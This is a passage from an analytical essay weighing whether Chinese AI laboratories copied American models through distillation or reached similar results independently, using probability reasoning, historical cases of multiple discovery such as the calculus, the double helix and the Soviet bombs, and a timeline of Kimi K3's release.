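The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of this kind of reasoning in *The Direction of Time* (1956). When both lamps in a room go out at once, he observed, people don't suppose that two bulbs happened to fail together. They look for a blown fuse. In general, suppose that two events $A$ and $B$ occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that

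$$P(A\text{ and }B)>P(A)\,P(B),$$

and that neither causes the other. According to Reichenbach's *common-cause principle*, there is then some earlier factor $C$ that makes both events more likely and accounts for the connection. Once one knows whether $C$ occurred, learning about $A$ gives no further information about $B$:

$$P(A\text{ and }B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C),$$

and the same holds when $C$ is absent.

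The principle gives a reason to look for a common cause of the successes, but it doesn't help in choosing among several. A hidden source is one candidate. Ripe knowledge is another, and Merton read multiples this way, as a sign that scientists far apart were "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Other candidates are DeepSeek's published papers, a larger supply of smuggled chips, and the news that American companies had already built such models.

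Philosophers have also found exceptions to it. In Elliott Sober's well-known example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so the two are correlated even though they have separate causes. AI models improved almost everywhere between 2023 and 2026, so some of the agreement between laboratories may have arisen in the same way.

The illustrative numbers can show what happens when ripeness is uncertain. The ripe-knowledge row assumed that each laboratory had a chance of exactly 0.6. Nobody knew beforehand how hard it would be to reach the frontier with the knowledge available in 2026. Say that there was an even chance that it was fairly easy, so that each laboratory would succeed with chance 0.9, and an even chance that it was hard, so that each would succeed with chance 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the probability of five successes is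 now

$$0.5\times0.9^5+0.5\times0.3^5=0.296.$$

That is almost four times the earlier figure and two and a half times the figure for a shared source. In this version, the laboratories' successes are correlated because they all faced the same problem, which was either easy for all of them or hard for all of them. No laboratory stole, borrowed or coordinated anything. The probability that any two laboratories both succeed is 0.45, well above the 0.36 expected if their successes were independent, so Reichenbach's condition holds, with ripeness as the common cause.

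Counting more laboratories doesn't help much when ripeness is uncertain. The ratio stays at about 2.5 in favour of ripe knowledge whether five laboratories succeed or ten, because in both explanations a single lucky circumstance gives every laboratory the same 0.9 chance of success. With a fixed chance of 0.6 instead, each further success would favour the shared source a little more, and ten out of ten would favour it by more than eleven to one. People who find a sixth or seventh Chinese success decisive, in either direction, usually assume they know how hard the problem was.

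### Both at once

The explanations in the table exclude one another, and real ones needn't. Suppose that the knowledge is ripe enough to give each laboratory a chance of 0.6 without help, and that a shared hidden source, if there is one, raises it to 0.9. With a chance of 0.2 that the source exists, the probability of five successes is

$$0.2\times0.9^5+0.8\times0.6^5=0.18,$$

which is higher than for either the fixed ripe-knowledge row or the shared-source row alone. After seeing the five successes, one should raise the probability that the source exists from 20% to about 65%.

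The same numbers that seem to favor the hidden-source reading also imply that the source made a limited difference. If the source never reduced any laboratory's chances, six of every nine laboratories that succeed with it would have succeeded without it. So even if the source certainly existed, we would expect only one or two of the five laboratories to have owed their success to it.

The explanation may also differ between laboratories. One company may rely on a rival's answers and another on its own research, and the count doesn't show how many successes came from each source.

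### Which laboratories succeeded, and which failed

A single success by the right laboratory can be worth more than the first five together. Add a sixth laboratory which is known to have had no access to the suspected source. If the knowledge was ripe, it had the same chance as the others, 0.6. If success required the source, its chance was perhaps 0.05. When it succeeds, the likelihood ratio between ripe knowledge and a shared source changes from 0.66 to

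$$0.66\times\frac{0.6}{0.05}=7.9,$$

so five successes that slightly favoured a shared source become six that favour ripe knowledge by nearly eight to one.

This result depends on knowing that the sixth laboratory lacked access. If there is an even chance that it had access, its chance of success under the shared-source explanation is 0.475, and the ratio rises only to 0.83. Anthropic has not published a count for Z.ai, Tencent or Xiaomi, but this is weak evidence that they lacked access to Claude, because Anthropic can count only the accounts it detects and links to a company. Their successes would be far more informative if we knew what they had access to.

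Failures matter in the same way, but the usual lists leave them out. The six companies behind the year's flagship releases are on those lists because they succeeded. Other Chinese companies also began training large models, then stopped. 01.AI, the Beijing company that the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and began building products on other companies' models.

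Suppose that three more laboratories tried and failed. If they had access to the same source as the five that succeeded, their failures are hard to reconcile with a source that nearly guarantees success, and the ratio rises from 0.66 to about 42 in favour of ripe knowledge. If they lacked access, the pattern is what a decisive hidden source would produce, and the ratio drops to about 0.05, or twenty to one in favour of the source. Both cases have five successes and three failures, so telling them apart would require a list of the Chinese companies that seriously tried and what each had access to, which nobody has published.

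## Past cases in which copying and independent invention were told apart

Historians have also had to work out what rival inventors had access to, and in some cases they did so by finding better records. The calculus, the double helix, the Soviet nuclear bombs and public-key cryptography show which records helped tell copying from independent invention, and how long those records took to turn up. These four cases can't show how often a suspicion of copying is right, because they are famous, their records survived, and a different selection could easily have consisted entirely of copying or entirely of independent invention.

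### The calculus

Isaac Newton worked out his form of the calculus in the mid-1660s but published very little of it for decades. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own version in 1684. Leibniz certainly had chances to learn from Newton's work. He visited London in 1673 and 1676, and between the visits he corresponded from Paris with John Collins, who passed work between mathematicians and shared Newton's results freely.

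In a paper printed in 1710, the mathematician John Keill wrote that Leibniz had published Newton's method under another name and with other symbols. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, whose president was Newton. According to a chapter summary at The Newton Project, the Society accepted Keill's explanation, Leibniz called Keill an upstart, and the Society appointed a committee. The Society received the committee's findings on 5 May 1712, along with a collection of letters, the *Commercium epistolicum*. Thomas Sonar attributes the quarrel more to the two men's associates than to the men themselves, but Newton secretly wrote much of the committee's report.

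The letters showed that Newton had been first and that Leibniz had seen some of Newton's results. The committee held that Keill had not wronged Leibniz, and many readers took this as a verdict of plagiarism. But someone who comes second and has had access to the first person's work can still make the discovery on their own.

Leibniz's own drafts decided the matter. He threw away very little and dated many of his papers. Eberhard Knobloch records that in 1673 Leibniz found a theorem for turning one area into another, which mathematicians now read as integration by parts, and the series

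$$\frac{\pi}{4}=1-\frac13+\frac15-\frac17+\cdots$$

In late October 1675 Leibniz began to write $\int$ for a sum, and in November he was using $d$ for a difference. He saw a manuscript of Newton's that the *Commercium* later printed, but Knobloch points out that this was a year after Leibniz's own discoveries. His surviving notes from that reading show that he copied mainly the passages on infinite series.

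Leibniz's drafts also contain mistakes. On 11 November 1675 he persuaded himself that $d(xy)=dx\,dy$, then noticed further down the same manuscript that this was wrong. The correct rule is $d(xy)=x\,dy+y\,dx$. Someone working from Newton's finished method would have had no reason to try the wrong rule first.

The two men also came at the subject differently. Newton thought of quantities that flow in time, each with a speed, which he later wrote as $\dot x$ and $\dot y$. To deal with $y=x^2$, he let a tiny moment $o$ pass:

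$$y+\dot y\,o=(x+\dot x\,o)^2=x^2+2x\dot x\,o+\dot x^2o^2.$$

Newton subtracted $y=x^2$, divided by $o$ and dropped the term that still contained $o$, which gave $\dot y=2x\dot x$. Leibniz started from lists of numbers. The differences between neighbours in a list add up to the last number minus the first, and he imagined the same sum with infinitely small differences. His rule $d(x^2)=2x\,dx$ has the same content as Newton's but doesn't mention time. A plagiarist can quickly change the symbols, but faking a different derivation is much harder. Whitty quotes a reviewer's term for such cases, *convergence*, in which lines of research that started in different directions meet.

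Leibniz had relied on his drafts before. In London in 1673 he told the mathematician John Pell about a method for working with differences, and Pell replied that it was already in print. Leibniz looked up the book, conceded the point, and offered his notes, which contained details missing from the book. Dated papers can be unreliable, though. Somebody, probably Leibniz, later changed the year on one manuscript from 1675 to 1673. The change didn't weaken his case, because even the true date was before he read Newton's manuscript.

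The drafts lay in Hanover until Carl Gerhardt published the most important of them in the mid-nineteenth century, roughly 140 years after Keill's charge.

### The double helix

Li and colleagues count the structure of DNA as a multiple discovery. They say Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling, at King's College London, independently proposed the double helix in 1953, the same year James Watson and Francis Crick published it from Cambridge. The popular story is nearly the opposite and comes from Watson's 1968 memoir. In it, Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins shows Watson one of her X-ray photographs, Photograph 51, and Watson sees at once that DNA is a helix. Many readers concluded that he and Crick had stolen the discovery.

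The photograph probably mattered less than a report in which the King's group summarised its work in December 1952 for other units funded by the Medical Research Council. Max Perutz, who ran the Cambridge unit, passed his copy to Watson and Crick. It contained Franklin's measurements of the wetter form of DNA, in which the pattern repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The bases, the units that carry the genetic message, lie 3.4 ångströms apart, so each turn of the helix has ten. The report also gave the crystal's symmetry, from which Crick realised that the molecule's two chains run in opposite directions.

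Historians disagree about how much Watson and Crick owed to these numbers. Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, argues that they could not have proposed the structure as early in 1953 without Franklin's results, and notes that Crick more than once called the report essential. Cobb (2025), in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data*, says the breakthrough used none of her data. In his account, the pair spent a month arranging cardboard shapes according to the rules of chemistry, and only afterwards saw that the result matched her findings. Cobb had taken a weaker position two years earlier in Genetics Unzipped's *What role did Rosalind Franklin really play in the discovery*, where he described the report's numbers as a starting point that Watson and Crick treated very freely. They tried twenty bases to a turn, and three chains with the bases on the outside.

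Elkin and Cobb are partly answering different questions. Crick could have concluded from the numbers that model-building was worth another attempt, and used them to rule out bad models, but he could not have learned from them how the bases pair. For that, he and Watson needed Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office and told them that they had the wrong chemical forms of the bases. Cobb says that Franklin was also using the wrong forms, because she had consulted the same textbooks. Elkin reads her notebooks differently and thinks that she had at least three of the four right. If Cobb is correct, the two groups made the same error without copying it from each other. A shared error is good evidence of a common source, but that source may be a publicly available textbook.

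The report was also less secret than the popular story suggests. Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort found a letter of January 1953 in which Pauline Cowan, a student at King's, told Crick about a talk Franklin was going to give. She added that he might not find it worth the journey, since Perutz already knew all about it. They also found a draft article for *Time* magazine that a journalist, Joan Bruce, had written in consultation with Franklin. The University of Manchester's summary, *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023), gives their conclusion that Franklin was "an equal member of a quartet". Watson and Crick still used her results without asking her, and in their paper they mentioned only knowing the "general nature" of the unpublished work at King's. The case therefore falls somewhere between open borrowing and use of a hidden source.

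The best evidence for a second discovery is a draft that Franklin finished on 17 March 1953, one day before Wilkins wrote to acknowledge the Cambridge manuscript. It describes a double-helical backbone for the wetter form of DNA, but not the base pairing, which explains how genes copy themselves. Li and colleagues are therefore about half right. Franklin seems to have reached the backbone without help from Watson and Crick's finished model, while they had help from her. A list of co-discoverers doesn't show when only one side worked independently of the other.

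Franklin's colleague Aaron Klug described the draft in 1968, fifteen years after she wrote it. Cobb and Comfort published the letter seventy years after it was written. Even dated documents need interpreting. On 18 July 1952 Franklin and Gosling signed a mock funeral notice for the "D.N.A. Helix (crystalline)", and some historians have taken it as proof that she rejected helices. Shea (2026), in *The Day the Helix Was Pronounced Dead*, notes that the word "crystalline" limits the joke to the drier form of DNA, whose X-ray patterns were confusing.

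### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Outsiders learned why in January 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying for Moscow. British investigators had questioned him because American codebreakers could read some wartime Soviet cables, a fact the US government kept from the public until 1995.

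According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the historian David Holloway credits Fuchs with key information on *implosion*, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and with a sketch of the American bomb that included important dimensions. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) calls the first Soviet bomb a "Sovietized" copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians no longer seriously dispute this, but they disagree about how much time the spying saved.

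- A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that Fuchs and the other known spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months.
- The Federation of American Scientists cites unnamed estimates of about two years.
- Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved months or even years. In his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) he thought that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them.

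Nobody can observe the Soviet programme without the spies, so all of these are judgements about a history that didn't happen. A lot depends on what was holding the programme up. Suppose that designing the bomb takes $D$ years, that producing the nuclear material takes $M$ years, and that both go on side by side. The bomb is ready after $\max(D,M)$ years. If spies shorten the design work by $s$ years, they save

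$$\max(D,M)-\max(D-s,M),$$

which is zero if the material was the slower part all along.

It may well have been. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Soviet scientists found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them in prospecting and mining. But the spies also reported on reactors and on ways to separate uranium, so they probably shortened $M$ as well as $D$.

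Soviet physicists could also do a good deal unaided. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had recently worked out that kilograms would be enough, where others had assumed tons. Both pairs had started from the same published paper by Peierls. Germany had excellent physicists too, but they never settled how much uranium was needed, and they never received the British report on the question that reached Washington and Moscow. Germany's failure doesn't show that a laboratory needed the report to succeed, because Holloway mentions other explanations, including a divided scientific community and a lack of eagerness, and the Soviet pair had done their calculation before the report arrived.

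That report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later. The Soviet project stayed small until the bombing of Hiroshima proved that such a bomb worked. Stalin then ordered his officials to spare no expense.

Copying the American design does not show that Soviet physicists lacked one of their own. Khariton later recalled that they had a better design by 1949. At the time, the leadership wanted the version that was known to work. When the physicists tested their own design in 1951, it weighed about half as much as the copy and was roughly twice as powerful.

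### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

The origin of the Soviet hydrogen bomb is still uncertain. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised the modern type in 1951. In it, an atomic bomb sits at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. The United States tested this design in November 1952. Soviet physicists came to a version of it in the spring of 1954 and tested it on 22 November 1955. They called the design Andrei Sakharov's Third Idea.

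Hans Bethe, a leading American bomb physicist, described Teller's insight as a stroke of genius outside the normal development of ideas. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russians could then have had the same idea three years later. The question depends on Bethe's description being accurate, but people who had worked for years on compressing fusion fuel may not have needed a stroke of genius to think of a more powerful way to compress it.

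Fuchs, the first suspect, had last had contact with the American work in 1946, when Teller was pursuing an earlier design, the *Classical Super*, that didn't work. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes Bethe's view that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have led to the same failure. Teller disagreed because Fuchs had also worked with John von Neumann on a design that used a form of compression by radiation. Both Bethe and Teller had reputations at stake. If the Soviet Union had gained a lot from Fuchs, the officials who slowed Teller down had given up an American lead.

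Documents from the Soviet archives give some support to each. According to Wellerstein and Geist, Fuchs had sent very detailed accounts, including of his work with von Neumann. Soviet physicists also ran a programme called *Truba* ("tube") on the Classical Super, a dead end they had evidently copied along with the useful ideas.

The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported another possibility, that Soviet scientists deduced the secret from the fallout of American tests. Fallout can reveal something about a bomb's design. After the Soviet test of August 1953, Bethe and three colleagues concluded from fallout alone that the bomb had a single stage, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. But Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that when his group collected fresh snow after the American test of 1952, a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated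 sample down the drain.

A third proposal is a spy whom nobody has caught. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes a book that claims there was one at Los Alamos, and reports that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. They have reason to keep an open mind because, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the atomic bomb, escaped historians' notice for seventy years.

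Wellerstein and Geist think that the answer may lie in the layered bomb of 1953, named *Sloika* after a pastry, which American experts had dismissed as a dead end. Ordinary explosives couldn't compress so large a mass well enough, and its designers struggled with this for months. An early Soviet drawing of the Third Idea shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end, a shield in the middle, and a Sloika at the other end, whereas the earliest American capsules were cylinders with a rod of plutonium down the middle. The Soviet design thus built on the programme's own earlier work, much as Leibniz's calculus grew out of his sums of differences. The drawing is decent evidence that the Soviet designers did most of the work themselves, though someone who had received only a hint about radiation could have made the same drawing.

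After seventy years, testimony hasn't settled whether Soviet physicists copied the key idea for the hydrogen bomb or found it independently. *Sakharov's third idea* (2012) quotes the *Scientific American* article's statement that no documents cover the crucial period and that historians have only three fragments of oral history. One participant, Lev Feoktistov, remembered rumours crediting the idea to Zeldovich, to Sakharov, to both, or to someone else. Credit was also disputed on the American side. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026), Teller refused to sign the hydrogen bomb patent with Ulam, and the two men left contrasting accounts.

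### Public-key cryptography

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and the receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. The receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University announced the idea of a public-key cipher in 1976, together with a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret over an open line. They did not have a complete cipher. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in 1977, called RSA after their initials. In December 1997 the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, revealed that its staff had made the same discoveries earlier. James Ellis had shown in 1970 that such a cipher was possible in principle, Clifford Cocks had found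 a working one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson had found the key-agreement method soon afterwards.

People could suspect from GCHQ's disclosure that the Americans had profited from a leak, or that the agency was claiming credit after the event. GCHQ released dated internal papers to counter the second suspicion. Outsiders have to trust the agency about the dates, but few cryptographers doubt them.

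The order of events is the best argument against a leak. GCHQ found the cipher before the key-agreement method, while the open researchers found them in the reverse order. Anyone who had leaked GCHQ's work to Diffie and Hellman in 1976 could have given them the cipher that their paper lacked. Rivest and his colleagues then tried and rejected dozens of schemes before they found theirs, which suggests that they didn't already know the answer.

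The details differ as well. Both ciphers multiply two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get a public number $n$. Cocks locks a message $m$ by computing

$$c=m^{n}\bmod n,$$

that is, the remainder when $m^n$ is divided by $n$. RSA uses $m^{e}\bmod n$, where the receiver can choose the exponent $e$ from many possible values. Whoever knows $p$ and $q$ can find a power that undoes the operation. With $p=3$ and $q=5$, Cocks's method turns the message 2 into 8, since $2^{15}$ leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 15, and $8^3=512$ leaves 2 again. His cipher is a special case of RSA, and a copyist might have started there and generalised. But Diffie and Hellman also saw that the keys could work in reverse, as a digital signature, a use that Ellis and his colleagues had missed.

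This is the clearest of the four cases of independent invention. Neither group had the other's results, and the Americans didn't know that anyone had succeeded. GCHQ had published nothing, yet outsiders caught up within about four years, which shows that outsiders can rediscover a closed organisation's secret without taking it. Cocks and the RSA team did share the public literature on number theory, and both began from a colleague's or a rival's argument that such a cipher ought to exist. The comparison with AI models is limited, since Cocks needed only an evening and no computer. Outsiders didn't learn that the discovery had been made twice until 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

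### The evidence that decided them

In three of these cases, someone had access to a rival's work but did not make full use of it. Leibniz copied out Newton's series when he already had his own calculus, Watson and Crick set aside some of the numbers they had been given, and the British report went unused in Moscow for a year. The American companies' account records are also mostly evidence of access, though millions of requests to Claude suggest a much more deliberate effort than Leibniz's visit to Collins.

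Whether an accuser publishes its evidence is also a poor guide to whether the accusation is true. The Royal Society published its letters but encouraged a false conclusion about Leibniz, while the US government hid its decoded cables for 45 years and was right about Fuchs. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld most of their records, but by the same reasoning this doesn't make their claims less likely to be true.

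Failed attempts are especially useful for telling copying from independent invention. Two groups may reach the same right answer because, as Sapir pointed out, everyone studies the same world, but that doesn't explain why they would make the same mistake. A shared failure, like the Classical Super and the Truba, therefore points to a common source, though that source may be something innocent, such as a textbook. Leibniz's false rule was a failure of his own, which points to independent work.

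For the Chinese laboratories, outsiders have plenty of testimony, some access to incidental details and a few reports of failures, but almost none of the private records that settled the older cases.

| Kind of evidence | Where it counted | What outsiders have for the Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Dated private records | Leibniz's drafts, Franklin's draft of March 1953, GCHQ's internal papers | Almost nothing. The companies publish technical reports when a model is ready, and keep their working notes and training logs |
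| Copied incidental details | The first Soviet atomic bomb matched the American one. The Third Idea and Cocks's cipher differed in detail from their counterparts | Some. Anyone can examine the released weights and published designs, and tests on the models can look for traces of a teacher. The training data stay private |
| Failed attempts | Leibniz's false product rule, the schemes that the RSA team rejected, the Truba | A little. DeepSeek described two methods that it tried and dropped for R1, while Moonshot has disclosed little about how it trained Kimi K3 |
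| Testimony | Fuchs's confession settled the main question in months. Memories of the Third Idea settled nothing | A lot, mostly from accusers, the accused and visitors. No insider at an accused laboratory is publicly known to have confessed |
| Opened archives | Soviet files from the 1990s, GCHQ's release in 1997 | None. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the account records, and the laboratories hold the rest |

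## Whether timing and access fit a hidden source

Outsiders know when American companies put their models on sale and when they withdrew them, even though they can't see the laboratories' training logs. A source must have been available early enough to affect the model it is supposed to explain. A laboratory that depends on a source should also fall behind if it loses access.

The order of events can sometimes rule out a suspected source. Leibniz saw Newton's manuscript a year after making his own discoveries, so he can't have taken them from it. Cutting off a laboratory's access to a suspected source gives less reliable evidence, because the laboratory can save the answers it has collected, and a model already trained on them keeps what it learned. Any loss of capability should appear only in later models, and by then other things have usually changed too.

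### Kimi K3 and Fable 5

Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of its K3 model". Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded the next day. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic boast that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in fifteen days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

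It's a good line, but 1 July was the second time that Fable went on sale.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days before K3's launch |
|---|---|---|
| By 23 February | Anthropic counts 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges with earlier Claude models | At least 143 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all customers | 34 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 15 |
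| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | 0 |

Customers had Fable for about eighteen days before K3 appeared, spread over a little more than five weeks. The dates come from an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. On 12 June, according to a company statement that Willison also quotes, Anthropic received a US government order to keep foreign nationals away from the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Customers had therefore had Fable for about three days in June, and they had it for another fifteen before K3 appeared.

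No reseller could offer Fable during the suspension. But according to Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. So a laboratory could have bought answers from June even if it hadn't used Fable itself in those three days.

Five weeks is still far too short to build K3 from scratch. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for a training run. If K3's run took that long and ended on launch day, it began in mid-April, almost two months before Fable's release, and Moonshot must have settled the architecture and most of the data even earlier. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May. Nobody has confirmed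 this, but even without it, the dates rule out Fable as the source of K3's pretraining, the long first phase of training.

The dates don't rule out fine-tuning on Fable's answers, since that phase of training comes later and is much shorter. DeepSeek's experiment with the smaller Qwen models used 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 800,000 answers in a little over three days, about the length of Fable's first period on sale. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign could have collected that many in about seven hours.

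Training on the answers wouldn't have taken long either. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in its first phase. If that many tokens take 90 days, then 4 billion take

$$\frac{4\times10^{9}}{15.5\times10^{12}}\times 90\text{ days}\approx 0.023\text{ days},$$

or about half an hour. Fine-tuning is slower in practice, because developers go over the examples several times and test the result, but even a hundred times as long would be little more than two days. Moonshot could have collected answers in June, trained on them during the suspension and repeated the exercise in early July.

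Xian's reply therefore rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable in two weeks, although Kratsios had not quite claimed that. Fable could still have made a smaller contribution at the end of K3's development. But if K3 needed only a few days of Fable's answers to come within a few points of Fable, it must already have been very good, so most of its ability would still need another explanation.

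### Opus as the teacher

Anthropic's own report gives little support to the focus on Fable. It describes Moonshot's campaign as one of several aimed at Opus, the family of Claude models below Fable. It states that Fable and the related Mythos models were involved in only one of its misuse cases, which was a case of distillation. The only laboratory it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills. Z.ai gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company.

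The White House named one model as the teacher, but Anthropic, which owns that model, has published evidence about a different one. The government may know something that Anthropic doesn't know or chose not to publish. Officials may also have named that model because it is the most famous.

If Opus was the teacher, the timing objection no longer applies. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout Fable's suspension. Nearly five months before K3 came out, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using earlier Claude models. Moonshot could have used answers collected that early in any phase of K3's training.

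But Opus was a weaker teacher. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that only Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol beat K3 on the Artificial Analysis index when K3 launched, which puts K3 ahead of every Opus model then on sale. If K3 learned from Opus and surpassed it, Moonshot's selection of answers and its own reinforcement learning must account for the difference. Fable was a strong enough teacher, but K3 would have had hardly any time to learn from it. The dates don't rule out that Moonshot used both, Opus for months and Fable for a few days at the end.

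The timing objection also applies only to K3. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 114 days after Fable returned, which is enough time for several rounds of collecting data and training.

### A lag of several months

AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, says that when OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with a new ability, Chinese equivalents regularly arrive about four to six months later. Interconnects puts the gap at three to five months after K3, and Epoch AI finds a "constant-ish lag" between the best closed models and the best open ones.

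This looks like copying, because a copier has to wait for the original to go on sale and then needs time to collect answers, train and test, so it can never come first. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is said to have told his researchers that distilling Claude might keep closing the gap but would hardly let them overtake.

Laboratories that rebuild something after seeing proof that it works would also lag by months, and Epoch AI gives an example in which copying was impossible. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy. It described the general design but withheld the program and the details of its architecture and training until 15 July 2021. A small academic team published a rival program, RoseTTAFold, that same day, having built it without being able to query AlphaFold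 2 or read those details. By Epoch AI's reading of a chart, RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and it may have used about half the computing power. RoseTTAFold came seven months later and performed slightly worse, which is close to the Chinese laboratories' usual record.

Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek and Moonshot had their own about four months after o1 was announced. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea in only about two weeks. That is hearsay, but if it's true, a well-equipped laboratory needed very little time once it knew that such a model was possible.

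A steady lag can even arise when no knowledge passes between the parties at all. Suppose a model's ability depends on *effective computing power*, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If the leader always has $r$ times as much as the follower, and both grow by a factor $G$ each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$L=\frac{\log r}{\log G}$$

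years. With a tenfold disadvantage and tenfold annual growth, both chosen for illustration, the lag is one year and stays at one year for as long as the ratio holds. If the follower finds a way to use its chips three times as well, the lag drops to about six months and stays there.

The tenfold disadvantage is plausible. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It considers three ways companies with so much less computing could compensate. They could invent better methods, but richer laboratories can afford more experiments and better-paid researchers. They could reproduce other people's methods, but the leaders can read the followers' papers too. Or they could train on answers from the leaders' models, which helps the followers much more than the leaders.

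Epoch AI therefore thinks that distillation is the most compelling explanation of how poorer laboratories could try to keep up. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs severalfold, but by less than tenfold. The evidence is patchy, since for the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the apparent saving was enormous on one mathematics test but only severalfold on hard science questions. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on the AIME, against 73% for the largest, so a follower still has to pay for a big model.

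Epoch AI also observes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies that only copied would have little reason to do this. Some of the experiments may have tested how best to use copied answers, but this spending is among the better signs that these laboratories do a good deal of their own research.

Epoch AI concluded in April that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably couldn't compete at the frontier. K3 came closer to the frontier than that forecast would suggest. Either Moonshot used its chips better than Epoch AI thought likely, with or without Claude's help, or it had more of them.

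Timing could in principle separate copying from rebuilding, because a copier must wait until it can query the model, while a rebuilder can begin at the announcement. Announcement and access usually come on the same day, but Anthropic's Mythos is an exception. The public has never had access to it, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill it, yet Interconnects notes that by mid-July American media had been discussing it for months. So well before 9 June, when rivals could first query a model of Fable's class, they knew what one could do. K3 appeared only five weeks later, which suggests that Moonshot was heading for that level anyway. This is weak evidence, because K3 didn't quite match Fable.

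### What happened after access was cut

Fable's suspension is a poor natural experiment. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, points out that Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 just days later. That timing doesn't show whether Z.ai depended on Fable, because Z.ai must have finished the model before the cut-off, and losing three days of Fable would have mattered little.

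American companies have also imposed longer-lasting restrictions. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to mostly Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. If Chinese progress depended on these models and the restrictions worked, the gap between American and Chinese models should have grown. But six months after OpenAI's block, DeepSeek's R1 had narrowed it to a few points, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in July 2026 than for most of 2025.

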